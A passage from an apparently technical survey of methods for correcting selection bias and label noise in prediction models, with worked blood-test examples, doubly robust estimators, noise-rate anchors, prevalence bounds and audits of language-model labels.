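ω₁₁ = (1 − β − α̂) / (1 − α̂ − β̂) and ω₀₁ = (β − β̂) / (1 − α̂ − β̂)

For a pair with true label 0, it averages to ω₁₀ℓ₁ + ω₀₀ℓ₀, where

ω₁₀ = (α − α̂) / (1 − α̂ − β̂) and ω₀₀ = (1 − β̂ − α) / (1 − α̂ − β̂)

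With the right rates, ω₁₁ and ω₀₀ are 1 and the other two are 0. Write c̄ for whichever average applies to a pair and ℓ for the loss on its true label. The theorem of Li and colleagues states that the bias of the doubly robust estimator is the absolute value of the average, over all pairs, of

(1 − e/ê) ĉ + (e/ê) c̄ − ℓ

(Their printed theorem has the indicator S instead of e in the first bracket, but the proof has e.)

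In the running example, suppose the developer believes that the test misses 20% of ill people when it actually misses 30%. Then ω₁₁ is 0.86 and ω₀₁ is 0.14, so each ill person counts as 0.86 of an ill person and 0.14 of a healthy one, and the estimated rate of illness falls from 18% to 15.4%. If the developer instead puts the false-positive rate α at 0.05 when it is 0.10, each healthy person counts as 0.08 of an ill person, and the estimate rises to 24.3%. This mistake is smaller but changes the estimate more, because it affects every healthy person and most people are healthy.

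The double robustness corollary follows from the formula. If α̂ and β̂ are correct, the estimator is unbiased as long as either the labelling probabilities or the imputed losses are correct for every pair. When the labelling probabilities are correct, e/ê is 1, the imputed losses cancel, and c̄ equals ℓ. When the imputed losses are correct, ĉ also averages to ℓ, so the terms in e/ê cancel.

The corollary does not protect against wrong noise rates. A developer who has the right labelling probabilities but underestimates β as 20% gets 15.4%, however good the imputation model is. The estimator tolerates errors in either the labelling probabilities or the imputation model, but not in both at once.

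Li and colleagues also bound how far the trained model's true loss can lie above its estimated loss. The bound contains the product of 1 + 2/C, where C is the lowest estimated labelling probability, and a factor that grows with 1/(1 − α̂ − β̂). Lowering C from 0.20 to 0.02 raises 1 + 2/C from 11 to 101.

### Which missing labels the theorem covers

In the terms used here, Li and colleagues assume that labels are missing at random. They define the labelling probability as the chance of seeing a rating given the features of the user and the item, and they estimate it from those features. They describe their ratings as missing not at random, because users are less likely to rate things they dislike, but their estimators allow labelling to depend on the true rating only as far as the features predict that rating.

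The formula would hold for any set of labelling probabilities, including ones that differ between liked and disliked items with the same features. But the developer would have to know these probabilities, which would require the true ratings of items that nobody rated.

When doctors prefer to test low-risk patients who look unwell, they test 40% of the ill and 18% of the healthy in that group. The joint loss still divides by the group's overall labelling probability of 0.20, so on average each ill person counts twice and each healthy person 0.89 times. The estimated illness rate is 20% for the low-risk group and 26% for the population, but the true rates are 10% and 18%. Imputation does not help, because an imputation model trained on the tested patients learns the same 20%.

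The theorem also requires the error rates to be the same for ratings that users post and ratings they keep to themselves, since the proof applies one α and one β to both. Fake ratings, which Li and colleagues list as a source of noise, are likely to break this condition because attackers post them, which makes false ratings more common among the posted ones.

### The MovieLens test

Li and colleagues tested how well each estimator measures the error of a given set of predictions. They started from MovieLens-100K, a public set of film ratings, and filled in the missing ratings with a model. They assigned each user-film pair a true probability of a positive rating, from 0.1 to 0.9, and drew the true ratings from these probabilities. They flipped 20% of the positive ratings and 10% of the negative ones. Films rated higher on the original five-point scale were more likely to have a recorded rating.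 For each pair, they drew the true rating and the decision to record it separately, so the test satisfies the theorem's assumptions.

They made each weight a random blend of the correct weight and a uniform one instead of using the exact labelling probabilities, so even a method with the right noise rates had imperfect weights.

They built six sets of predictions with deliberate faults. One, ROTATE, predicts 0.9 for the films a user is least likely to like and is 0.2 too low for all the others. The table shows the relative error of each estimate of ROTATE's average loss, where 0.125 means the estimate is off by 12.5%.

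| | No noise correction | Noise correction, true rates | Noise correction, estimated rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection correction | 0.125 | 0.024 | 0.087 |
| Imputation | 0.366 | 0.357 | 0.362 |
| Weighting | 0.110 | 0.013 | 0.060 |
| Doubly robust | 0.106 | 0.009 | 0.056 |

Weighting alone reduced the error only from 0.125 to 0.110, while noise correction alone reduced it to 0.024 and the two together reduced it to 0.013. The doubly robust estimator with noise correction had the lowest error, 0.009. Imputation was worse than no correction, whether or not it was combined with noise correction, which shows how much it depends on the quality of the imputed losses.

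Which correction reduces the error more depends on the predictions. For SKEW, a set of predictions scattered at random around the true probabilities, the error was 0.179 with no correction, 0.136 with noise correction alone, 0.116 with weighting alone, 0.068 with both, and 0.039 with the doubly robust version of both. Noise correction reduced the error more than weighting did in the other five sets, but the doubly robust estimator with both corrections had the lowest error in all six.

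Estimating the noise rates raised the doubly robust estimator's error for ROTATE about sixfold, from 0.009 to 0.056, though Li and colleagues describe the loss from estimating them as slight. Noise correction without weights did better than this when it used the true rates. With estimated rates, the doubly robust estimator still beat every method that left the noise uncorrected, in all six sets of predictions.

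### Tests on real ratings

Li and colleagues alternate between training the prediction model on the doubly robust loss and training the imputation model to predict the updated prediction model's corrected losses. They also update the estimated noise rates during training. A separate logistic regression estimates the labelling probabilities.

Li and colleagues tested the method on three data sets. Coat has 6,960 ratings of coats that 290 users chose for themselves and 4,640 ratings of coats picked at random. Music has 311,704 self-selected ratings of songs and 54,000 random ones. KuaiRec has about 4.7 million records of how much of each short video people watched. The random ratings allow a test without selection bias. For these tests, they again state noise rates of 0.20 and 0.10, which implies that they added label errors here too. The table gives AUC on the unselected test data.

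| | Coat | Music | KuaiRec |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.619 | 0.632 | 0.621 |
| Noise correction alone | 0.621 | 0.650 | 0.645 |
| Weighting alone | 0.625 | 0.648 | 0.636 |
| Doubly robust alone | 0.633 | 0.654 | 0.643 |
| Best competing method | 0.641 | 0.662 | 0.665 |
| Noise correction and imputation | 0.627 | 0.664 | 0.667 |
| Noise correction and weighting | 0.636 | 0.664 | 0.671 |
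| Noise correction and doubly robust | 0.651 | 0.671 | 0.662 |

Adding noise correction improved all three selection corrections on all three data sets, but the gains over the best competing method were at most 0.01. The doubly robust version was the best of the three on Coat and Music but the worst on KuaiRec. The real data support correcting both problems, though the advantage is much smaller than in the MovieLens simulation.

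### Health records in which illness affects selection

In biostatistics, Beesley and Mukherjee developed a joint correction for a harder kind of selection, in which the chance of entering the data depends on true disease status as well as on other characteristics (Beesley, 2020, *Using SAMBA*, an introduction to their software). For example, people who are ill are more likely to go to a hospital and appear in its records, even after allowing for age and other recorded features. To handle this kind of selection, the method assumes that the records contain no false diagnoses, so α is 0, but it lets the false-negative rate vary with such things as the number of visits a patient has made.

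Their aim is to estimate how disease risk depends on a patient's characteristics, using logistic regression. Let r be the share of patients with given characteristics whose records show the disease, and let g be the labelling probability of ill people divided by that of healthy people. The true odds of disease in the population are

p / (1 − p) = [r / (1 − β − r)] / g

The part in square brackets removes the effect of missed diagnoses and gives the odds among the patients in the data. Dividing by g removes the effect of selection.

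Suppose the doctors again favour low-risk patients who look unwell, but use a test that never flags a healthy person and misses 30% of the ill. Of the 1,600 people tested, 320 are ill and 224 test positive, so r is 0.14. The doctors tested 40% of the ill and 17.8% of the healthy, so g is 2.25. The formula gives odds of 0.14/0.56 = 0.25, and dividing by 2.25 gives 0.11, or a rate of 10%, which is the true rate. The joint loss of Guerdan and colleagues would give 20%.

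But g cannot be estimated from the data set alone, so Beesley and Mukherjee also use the disease's known frequency in the population. They try several values of g and work out the false-negative rate that each implies. If 10% of the low-risk group is ill and g is 2.25, then 20% of the tested people are ill, and a positive rate of 14% means the test finds 70% of them. If g is 5, then 36% are ill and the test finds only 39%. Values below about 1.5 are impossible, because there would be more positive tests than ill people. The method therefore takes the overall rate of illness as an input and estimates how risk differs between patients. Their earlier work suggests that this estimate often changes little with the chosen value of g.

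If g is the same for everyone, it leaves comparisons between patients unchanged, as case-control sampling does when the labels are correct. Selection distorts the comparison between men and women, for example, only if illness changes the chance of entering the data more for one sex than for the other.

### Two tests against known answers

Beesley and Mukherjee (2022), in *Case studies in bias reduction and inference for electronic health record data*, applied the method to data from the Michigan Genomics Initiative, which recruits mainly surgical patients at one health system. They chose two questions whose answers were available from other sources.

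Beesley and Mukherjee examined whether women are less likely than men to have cancer. In national figures, women's odds are 7% to 21% lower, depending on the years. Of the 43,339 patients in the Michigan data, 54% had a cancer diagnosis, compared with a lifetime risk of about 40% in the population. Without correction, women's odds in the Michigan data were 10% lower than men's, within the national range. Weighting the patients by age, other illnesses and similar features, but not by cancer diagnosis, made women's odds up to 15% higher than men's. With weights that included the cancer diagnosis, women's odds were about 16% lower than men's. Correcting for missed diagnoses made little difference, because few cancers seemed to be missing from the records.

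Weights that depend on the diagnosis must account for its errors. In the low-risk example, 14% of the tested people are positive, but only 0.7 × 10% = 7% would be positive if the doctors tested the whole group. Each positive result therefore gets a weight of 7/14 = 0.5, and each negative result gets 93/86 = 1.08. The weighted positive rate is 7%, and dividing by 0.7 gives the true rate of 10%.

The other question was how 43 genetic variants affect the risk of age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease. Local doctors treat many of these patients, so Beesley and Mukherjee expected the hospital's records to miss many cases. They compared their estimates with those of an international study of more than 16,000 advanced cases and 18,000 controls. The table shows the results for 30,041 Michigan patients. Concordance is 1 if two sets of estimates match exactly. The last column is the average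 standard error divided by that of the international study.

| | Concordance | Average percentage error | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.61 | 81% | 2.2 |
| Weighting alone | 0.82 | 85% | 4.2 |
| Noise correction alone | 0.76 | 75% | 3.1 |
| Both | 0.85 | 90% | 5.6 |

Applying both corrections gave the highest concordance but also the largest percentage error, and the standard errors were two and a half times as large as with no correction. Beesley and Mukherjee concluded that noise correction without weights worked best overall, because the disease seemed to have little effect on who entered the data. The international estimates are an imperfect benchmark, because studies that select the strongest associations tend to overestimate them.

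The assumption of no false diagnoses limits where the method applies. *Statistical inference for association studies in the presence of binary outcome misclassification (2023)* calls it a strong assumption. In the macular degeneration study, allowing for a false-positive rate of 3% or 4% improved the results slightly, and higher rates made them worse. The assumption would be badly wrong for the blood test in the running example, where more than half of the positive results in the low-risk group are false. The method is still in use, and Beesley and Rix (2026) released version 1.0.0 of the *SAMBA* software in June 2026.

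### Combining recorded labels with a few true ones

Researchers who have true labels for some people can estimate both error rates, so they don't need to assume that α is 0. In their study of high blood pressure and Alzheimer's disease, Shen and colleagues estimate the effect once from the weighted autopsies and once from the corrected clinical diagnoses. The clinical estimate needs no selection weights if it includes every patient, because the patients are a random sample of the health system's members.

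They then average the two estimates. The simplest version weights each by its number of patients, and a refined version chooses the share b of the autopsy estimate that minimises the variance of the result. If V₁ is the variance of the autopsy estimate, V₂ that of the clinical estimate and K their covariance, the best share is

b = (V₂ − K) / (V₁ + V₂ − 2K)

If the two estimates were independent and the autopsy estimate had twice the standard error, V₁ would be four times V₂ and b would be 0.2. Shen and colleagues report that their estimators reduced bias and improved precision. They assume that the decision to consent to an autopsy is unrelated to true disease status among people with the same blood pressure and other recorded features. Beesley and Mukherjee's method avoids this kind of assumption, but it assumes there are no false diagnoses and relies on outside figures for how common the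 disease is.

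## Estimating the labelling probabilities and noise rates

The joint loss divides by e(x) and by 1 − α − β, but a data set of recorded labels contains neither quantity. The health service knows whom it tested and which results were positive. It does not know which results were wrong or, unless its doctors followed a written rule, how likely each patient was to be tested. A developer therefore has to estimate both quantities, often under assumptions that they cannot check with the same data.

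### One equation with two unknowns

The developer can estimate a group's recorded rate, r = α + (1 − α − β)p, from the test results, but knows neither the noise rates α and β nor the true rate p. If an outside source supplies p for one group, the formula becomes a linear equation in α and β. A second group with a different known p gives a second equation, which is enough to solve for both noise rates. Suppose a separate study finds that 10% of low-risk people and 50% of high-risk people are ill, and their recorded rates are 16% and 40%. The true rates differ by 40 points and the recorded rates by 24, so 1 − α − β = 24/40 = 0.6. The low-risk group then gives 0.16 = α + 0.6 × 0.10, so α is 0.10 and β is 0.30.

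An anchor is a case or average whose true probability the developer assumes to be known. Guerdan and colleagues describe three kinds:

- A minimum anchor is a case that certainly does not have the condition, such as a patient whom a highly accurate test has cleared. Its true rate is 0, so its recorded rate is α.
- A maximum anchor is a case that certainly has the condition, such as a patient with a diagnosis from a biopsy. Its true rate is 1, so its recorded rate is 1 − β.
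- A base-rate anchor is the average true rate in the whole population. Specialists estimate such averages for many conditions, including undiagnosed heart attacks.

Because the recorded rate rises with the true rate, the lowest recorded rate is α if a minimum anchor exists, and the highest is 1 − β if a maximum anchor exists. The developer can therefore estimate α and β from these extremes without knowing which cases are certain.

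A developer may also already know one of the noise rates. Any two of these pieces of information determine α and β, unless both are about the same rate. A minimum anchor gives only α, so it doesn't help if α is already known, and the same is true of a maximum anchor and β.

A base-rate anchor works only if the recorded and true rates are for the same population. Suppose the developer knows that α is 0.10 and that 18% of the population is ill. The weighted recorded rate of 20.8% gives 1 − α − β = 0.108/0.18 = 0.6, the correct value. The unweighted rate of 28% gives 0.18/0.18 = 1, so β would be −0.10, which is impossible. When labels are selected, this anchor requires the labelling probabilities, and any error in them affects the estimated noise rates.

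### When no case is certain

The maximum anchor fails if nobody is certain to be ill. Suppose the highest true rate in any group is 0.85. The highest recorded rate is then 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.61, and the developer estimates β as 0.39 instead of 0.30. The estimate of 1 − α − β is 0.51 instead of 0.60, so every corrected rate is the true rate divided by 0.85. The high-risk group's rate becomes 59% instead of 50%, and the population's 21.2% instead of 18%. A patient with a true risk of 45% gets a forecast of 53%.

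The error is larger if the developer has only the two risk groups. The minimum and maximum anchors then give α = 0.16 and β = 0.60, and the corrected rates are 0% for the low-risk group and 100% for the high-risk group. These estimates fit the records exactly, because a test with these error rates would also produce 16% positives in the low-risk group if nobody there were ill and 40% in the high-risk group if everybody there were ill.

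Guerdan and colleagues could check their anchors in the Oregon health insurance data, because they had added the label errors themselves and still had the true outcomes. A network trained on the true outcomes predicted risks from practically zero to about 0.85 without the insurance offer and about 0.81 with it, so the minimum anchor was reasonable and the maximum anchor was wrong. When they paired the maximum anchor with either the minimum or the base rate, the joint loss estimated the effect of the offer poorly, and its results varied more from run to run. Pairing the minimum anchor with the base rate worked well. The maximum anchor also failed on the job-training data.

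A small violation of the anchor assumption can cause an error larger than a small effect. The outcomes under the offer had no added errors, but the maximum anchor would estimate their false-negative rate as 0.19. The forecasts would be too high by a factor of 1/0.81 with the offer and 1/0.85 without it. If the average risk were 30% in both cases, the corrected averages would be 37.0% and 35.3%, and the difference of 1.7 points would exceed the true effect of 1.5 points. A developer who lacks the true outcomes cannot run this check, and Guerdan and colleagues recommend choosing anchors with domain experts.

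Selection makes anchors scarce because cases with extreme risks get few labels. A judge jails the defendants who seem most likely to flee, and doctors rarely test people who are plainly well. Suppose 50 patients are certain to be healthy and each has a 2% chance of being tested. On average, only one of them has a result, and an estimate of α from one result is either 0 or 1. Overlap is usually defended on the grounds that clear-cut cases go through a different administrative procedure, but excluding those cases makes the problem worse because they would have been the best anchors.

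Picking the highest of many estimated rates also favours rates that are high by chance. If 20 groups of 100 patients all have an underlying recorded rate of 0.70, the highest observed rate will be about 0.79 on average, so the estimate of β will be about 0.21 instead of 0.30.

### Using a group of clear cases instead of one

de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, avoid relying on the estimate at a single point. Selective classification means that a classifier may decline to judge the cases it is unsure about, and has nothing to do with selective labels.

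In the running example, the developer would train a program to pick out a group of tested patients, at least 5% of the total, with the highest share of positive results. The share of negative results in that group is the estimate of β. A similar search for the patients most likely to test negative gives the estimate of α. With more than two categories, the developer repeats the search for each one.

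The estimate is unstable if the minimum group size is too small, and a group that is too large includes people who are not ill. de Juan and colleagues plotted the estimate against the number of accepted cases and found that it fluctuates at first, then levels off, and then drops as the program has to accept cases from other categories. The best choice is the largest group for which the estimate is still level.

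They proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the estimated noise rates for a category is at most

C(R + ε) + √(2 ln(k/δ) / m)

Here k is the number of categories and m the number of accepted cases. R is the share of cases from other categories in the purest possible group of the required size, and ε measures how far the chosen group falls short of the best one. With two categories, C is 2/(1 − α − β), which is 3.3 for the blood test.

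The last term reflects chance. It is 0.09 with two categories, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 accepted cases, and four times as many cases halve it. By contrast, the error in the rate estimated at a single anchor point can shrink very slowly when there are many features. For a rate that varies smoothly with 16 features, the worst-case formula that de Juan and colleagues cite implies that halving the error can take about 260,000 times as many cases.

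The term with R does not shrink as the developer collects more data. If the clearest group is 85% ill, R is 0.15, and the guarantee allows an error of up to 0.5 from this term. The actual error would be 0.09, the same as with the maximum anchor, so the guarantee is loose. The method still needs cases that are almost certain, however. With only the two risk groups, it would estimate β at 0.60, as the anchors did.

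The experiments tested two versions of the method. One gives each case a score and accepts those above a threshold, and the other trains a classifier that is penalized for each case it rejects. The experiments added label errors to four data sets, either by spreading 20% of the labels evenly over the other categories or by moving 45% to one particular category. The table gives the average absolute error in the estimated noise rates.

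| | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | Letter | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% noise, anchor | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.044 | 0.022 |
| 20% noise, threshold | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.019 |
| 20% noise, rejection cost | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.021 |
| 45% noise, anchor | 0.029 | 0.016 | 0.046 | 0.039 |
| 45% noise, threshold | 0.036 | 0.033 | 0.014 | 0.044 |
| 45% noise, rejection cost | 0.015 | 0.008 | 0.014 | 0.045 |

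Both versions beat the anchor method on all four data sets at 20% noise. At 45%, the rejection-cost version beat the anchor method on three data sets, but the anchor method was best on Satellite. The anchor method also beat the threshold version on every set except Letter.

The method assumes class-conditional noise and may work poorly for rare categories. It was tested only on data where every case had a label. When some cases are unlabelled, the method still applies if labelling depends only on recorded features, because the noise rates among the labelled cases are then the same as among all cases. However, R grows if the clearest cases are the unlabelled ones.

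### Labelling probabilities close to zero

The labelling probability e(x) seems easier to estimate than the noise rates, because the records show whether the doctors tested each patient, and a developer can train an ordinary classifier to predict S from the features. But an error in e(x) matters far more when e(x) is small. Estimating 0.50 as 0.51 changes the weight 1/e(x) from 2.00 to 1.96, while estimating 0.02 as 0.01 changes it from 50 to 100.

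*Residual-on-Residual Regression as a Tool for Effect Estimation in Observational Data* (2026) presents simulations with steadily weaker overlap. As the share of cases with a probability outside 5% to 95% rose from 1.8% to 29.9%, the largest weight grew from about 15 to 105. The typical error of a doubly robust estimator rose from 0.12 to 0.46, and its calculated standard error increasingly understated the real variation. The error of an estimator that does not divide by the probability rose only from 0.10 to 0.14. However, that estimator gives the average effect of a treatment, while the health service needs a risk for each kind of patient.

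Perfect knowledge of the selection process does not solve the problem. In the main scenario of *Selection Bias Correction in Retail Intelligence* (2026), one group had a 90% chance of selection and another a 1% chance. Weighting was off by 6.1 percentage points even when the model for the weights had the correct structure. Stratification, which estimates each group's rate separately and averages the rates by population share, had an error 758 times smaller. The paper recommends switching to stratification if any of three warning signs appears:

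- the weighted sample still differs from the target by more than 0.10 standard deviations on a feature
- the largest weight is more than 100 times the median
- the effective sample size, which measures how much information survives the weighting, is below 50%

In the paper's data, the difference was 2.2 standard deviations and the largest weight was 681,289 times the median, but the effective sample size was 93.5%. A developer who checked only that figure would have missed the failure. Stratification also needs some labels in every group.

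Some methods deal with poor overlap by changing the target population. The weights in *Partially Retargeted Balancing Weights for Causal Effect Estimation Under Positivity Violations* (2025) match the original population less closely in return for lower bias and variance. The estimate then describes a somewhat different population from the one the health service has to treat.

### Selection for unrecorded reasons

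If doctors also base testing on how ill a patient looks, the joint loss needs separate labelling probabilities for ill and healthy patients, and many pairs of probabilities fit the same records. Suppose the test makes no errors and 160 of the 1,600 tested low-risk patients are ill. If 10% of the 6,400 untested patients are also ill, the doctors tested 160 of 800 ill people, or 20%. If 30% of the untested are ill, they tested 160 of 2,080, or about 8%. Both cases give the same records and the same estimate of e(x).

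*A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) estimates an upper limit on the error that a medical prediction model trained on selected patients will have in the target population. In experiments on All of Us, a large US health research programme, the limit was usually valid and no more than 0.17 above the true log loss in 95% of cases. Simpler methods made the models look much safer than they were. The quality of the limit depended on how well the recorded variables predicted selection, and the limit was less reliable when selection was strong.

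### Bounds instead of a single estimate

When unrecorded factors leave the answer undetermined, the common alternative, according to *Sharp Bounds on Continuous Treatment Effects under Unobserved Confounding* (2026), is to report every value that is compatible with the data. The method is easy to apply to a rate of illness:

P(Y = 1) = P(Y = 1 | S = 1) P(S = 1) + P(Y = 1 | S = 0) P(S = 0)

The health service can estimate everything except P(Y = 1 | S = 0), the rate among the untested. With known noise rates, it can work out that 30% of the tested are ill. The tested make up 32% of the population, so they contribute 9.6 percentage points to the overall rate. The untested make up the other 68% and contribute between 0 and 68 points, so the true rate is between 9.6% and 77.6%.

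This range is wide because it rests on no assumptions about untested people. Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, narrow it by assuming that untested people are no more likely to be infected than tested people, since health authorities mostly tested people with symptoms or known contacts. In the running example, this lowers the upper limit to 30%. If the assumption holds within each risk group, the upper limits are 10% for the low-risk group and 50% for the high-risk group, so the rate for the whole population is at most 18%.

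Bounds can be enough for a decision. Suppose the service offers a scan to anyone with a risk above 29%. Without any assumption about the untested, the high-risk group's rate is between 40% and 60%, so its members should be offered a scan. The low-risk group's rate is between 2% and 82%, so it could be above or below 29%. The assumption about the untested lowers the upper limit to 10%, so members of this group should not be offered one.

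Manski and Molinari applied the method to early pandemic data, when false negatives were common and authorities had tested fewer than 2% of people. They treated all positive results as correct and assumed that between 60% and 90% of negative results were correct. By 6 April 2020, the infection rate was between 0.1% and 51.7% in Illinois, between 0.8% and 64.5% in New York and between 0.3% and 51.0% in Italy. Although these ranges were wide, they implied that at most 8.6% of infected Italians had died, compared with 12.5% of confirmed cases.

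In *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, Stoye (2020) objects to the assumption about negative results. If up to 40% of negative results may be wrong, the upper limit on prevalence can never fall below 40%, even if nobody tests positive. If 10% of tests are positive, the assumption also implies that the test finds only 22% to 53% of infections, which is implausibly low.

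He puts limits on the test's accuracy instead, assuming that it finds between 70% and 95% of infections, so β is between 0.05 and 0.30. He also limits κ, which is infected people's odds of being tested divided by uninfected people's odds. A κ of 1 means that infection does not affect testing, and a higher κ means that tests are better targeted. The table shows the upper limits on the infection rate on 6 April 2020.

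| | Illinois | New York | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of population tested | 0.5% | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| Share of tests positive | 19.5% | 40.8% | 18.4% |
| Upper limit, Manski and Molinari | 51.7% | 64.5% | 51.0% |
| Upper limit, Stoye, κ at least 1 | 27.9% | 58.3% | 26.3% |
| Upper limit, Stoye, κ at least 2 | 16.2% | 41.4% | 15.3% |
| Upper limit, Stoye, κ at least 5 | 8.9% | 26.4% | 8.4% |

In the running example, κ also equals the odds of illness among the tested divided by the odds among the untested. The odds among the tested are 0.30/0.70 = 0.43. If κ is 2, the odds among the untested are 0.21, a rate of 17.6%, and the population's rate is 0.32 × 30% + 0.68 × 17.6% = 21.6%. If κ is 5, the population's rate is 15.0%. The actual κ is about 3.0, which gives 18%. A developer who can defend a κ between 2 and 5 can narrow the range of possible population rates from 68 percentage points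 to about 7, but nothing in the data supports those limits on κ. Stoye notes that κ could even be below 1, for example if testing carries a stigma.

Developers can also train decision rules on bounds. *Partial Identification Learning with Categorical Treatments for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) simulated 12,000 cases in which an unrecorded factor influenced both treatment and outcome. As that influence grew, rules based on ordinary regression quickly got worse, while rules based on bounds stayed close to the best worst-case rule. These bounds require an instrument, something that affects who gets treated but has no other connection with the outcome. In bail data, the near-random assignment of defendants to lenient and strict judges can serve as the instrument.

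### Testing a random sample

Manski and Molinari conclude that better data would be preferable to stronger assumptions, and that random testing would help enormously. In the running example, the low-risk group's rate could be anywhere from 2% to 82%. Suppose the service now gives the same blood test to 300 randomly chosen untested low-risk people, and about 16% test positive. Correcting for the known noise rates gives a rate of 10% among the untested, with a standard error of 3.5 points. The estimate for the whole group is then also 10%, with a standard error of about 3 points, regardless of why doctors tested the others.

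The service can also estimate the noise rates by giving a random sample of patients both the blood test and a perfect one. With 500 patients, the standard error is about 1.7 points for the rate of illness and 1.5 points for α. It is 4.8 points for β, because only about 90 of the 500 are ill. If people who feel well refuse to take part, the sample is no longer random and selection bias returns.

### Language-model labels that depend on the outcome

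Language models can label every case cheaply, so no labels are missing, but some are still wrong. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) used a language model to mark which of 35,618 LinkedIn job postings offered remote work, and estimated how much more those jobs pay. Here the noisy label is a feature and the salary is the outcome.

The model wrongly marked fewer than 1% of the on-site jobs as remote in every group of similar postings, but it missed 55% of the remote jobs. Within the same group, the remote jobs it missed paid about 8% more than those it found. Short postings often mention remote work at the top, while long ones, which tend to advertise better-paid jobs, may mention it only once. As a result, the estimated pay gap was about 9%, compared with about 15% after correction. When Farahat kept the same number of misses but chose them at random, about two thirds of the bias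 disappeared.

The usual correction with α and β would not fix this, because the false-negative rate depends on the salary. More postings would not help either. Farahat drew 200 new samples of the same size from the data, and the uncorrected 95% confidence interval missed the true value in all of them.

Farahat audits a few postings from every group, including ones that the model did not mark as remote. Checking only the marked ones would have made the labels look excellent. The misses, remote postings that the model did not mark, were about 7% of all postings, so a plain random sample of 100 would contain about seven, spread over all the groups. The audit therefore samples some groups more heavily, and a single audited posting can represent 300 others. A language model did the first reading, and Farahat made or settled every final decision. The readers do not see the salary. When a reader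 did see it, their judgements followed pay about three times as steeply, although this difference was not conclusive.

The correction starts with the average label and adds the average difference between the true value and the label in the audited sample. Suppose the health service had given the blood test to all 10,000 patients, and 20.8% were positive. If a perfect test on 500 random patients finds a rate 2.8 points lower than their blood tests did, the corrected rate is 18%. This works whatever causes the errors, and it needs neither α nor β. The gain over using the audit alone depends on how accurate the labels are. With this blood test, the standard error is 1.6 points, hardly better than the 1.7 points from the 500 perfect tests alone. If both error rates were 2%, it would be 0.6 points.

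### Expert estimates of outcomes that nobody can see

Sometimes no audit is possible because the decision prevents anyone from observing the outcome. For example, doctors may withdraw life support from a patient who remains in a coma after a cardiac arrest if they expect no recovery. The patient then dies, and nobody can find out whether they would have woken up.

*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,497 such patients from one US hospital. The outcome was usable for 1,068. For the other 1,429, doctors had withdrawn life support or another event, such as organ failure, had cut treatment short. Three to five experts read a summary of each of these cases and estimated the chance that the patient would have recovered with continued treatment.

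The researchers trained neural networks on the observed outcomes and added a penalty for forecasts that differed from the experts' average. They also gave extra weight to observed patients who did not recover. The table compares three settings. The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better.

| | AUC, observed outcomes | Brier score, observed outcomes | Average gap from experts, unseen outcomes |
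|---|---|---|---|
| Observed outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Moderate use of expert estimates | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Strong use of expert estimates | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

The AUC is almost the same in all three rows, so a developer who tested only how well the networks ranked patients with observed outcomes would see almost no difference between them. But the network trained only on observed outcomes gave the other patients much higher chances of recovery than the experts did. About 68% of the patients with observed outcomes had recovered, and the network applied what it learned from them to patients whom doctors had judged to be much sicker.

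The network closest to the experts has a Brier score of 0.407, which is worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% for everyone would get. This is partly because that setting gave patients who did not recover 32 times the normal weight.

Agreement with the experts also doesn't establish accuracy. The experts had case summaries, while the networks had only nine early variables, such as age, heart rhythm and motor response, so the experts may have known some of the unrecorded reasons for the doctors' decisions. But they may also have shared the doctors' pessimism, and no data can show whether the patients who died would have recovered.

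## When unlabelled cases are recorded as negative

Many medical data sets have no missing outcomes because the people who built them gave the label 0 to every patient without a test result. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, find this practice in models that predict sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection) and infections caught in hospital. Some definitions of sepsis depend on a laboratory test, so an untested patient counts as negative. Developers usually defend the practice by arguing that a model trained only on tested patients might apply only to the small share of patients whom doctors test.

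### How missing tests become false negatives

Suppose the health service labels its 6,800 untested patients 0, and that, for now, its test makes no errors. An ill patient then gets the label 1 only if a doctor orders the test. In the low-risk group this happens with probability 0.20, so the false-negative rate is 0.80. In the high-risk group the false-negative rate is 0.20. In general, the false-negative rate is 1 − e(x) and the false-positive rate is zero. Every patient now has a label, so the selection bias has become instance-dependent noise.

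The real test also misses 30% of ill patients and flags 10% of healthy ones, so an ill patient gets the label 1 with probability 0.7e(x) and a healthy patient with probability 0.1e(x).

| | Low-risk | High-risk | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share truly positive | 10% | 50% | 18% |
| People with the label 1 | 256 | 640 | 896 |
| Share with the label 1 | 3.2% | 32% | 8.96% |
| False-positive rate | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
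| False-negative rate | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.63 |

Only 8.96% of the population has a positive label, half the true rate. A class-conditional correction with the error rates in the last column correctly estimates that 18% of the population is ill, but it puts the rate at 1.4% in the low-risk group and 85% in the high-risk group, which is wrong for both. One pair of error rates cannot fit both groups, because the noise depends on how often doctors test each group.

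Recording unlabelled cases as negative can also reverse the risk ranking of two groups. Suppose 40% of one group of patients and 30% of another are ill, and doctors test 20% of the first group and 50% of the second. Even with an error-free test, the recorded rates are 8% and 15%, so a model trained on these records ranks the healthier group as higher risk.

A developer can undo all this if the data still show who was tested. Dividing the recorded rates of 3.2% and 32% by the labelling probabilities gives the rates among the tested, 16% and 40%. Correcting these for the test's errors gives 10% and 50%. Often, however, the data set keeps only the label, and a 0 may mean either a negative test or no test.

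### Learning from positive and unlabelled examples

Positive-unlabelled learning deals with data in which some positive cases have a label and every other case could be positive or negative. Health records often have this form, since they list the diseases that doctors have diagnosed but not the ones a patient lacks.

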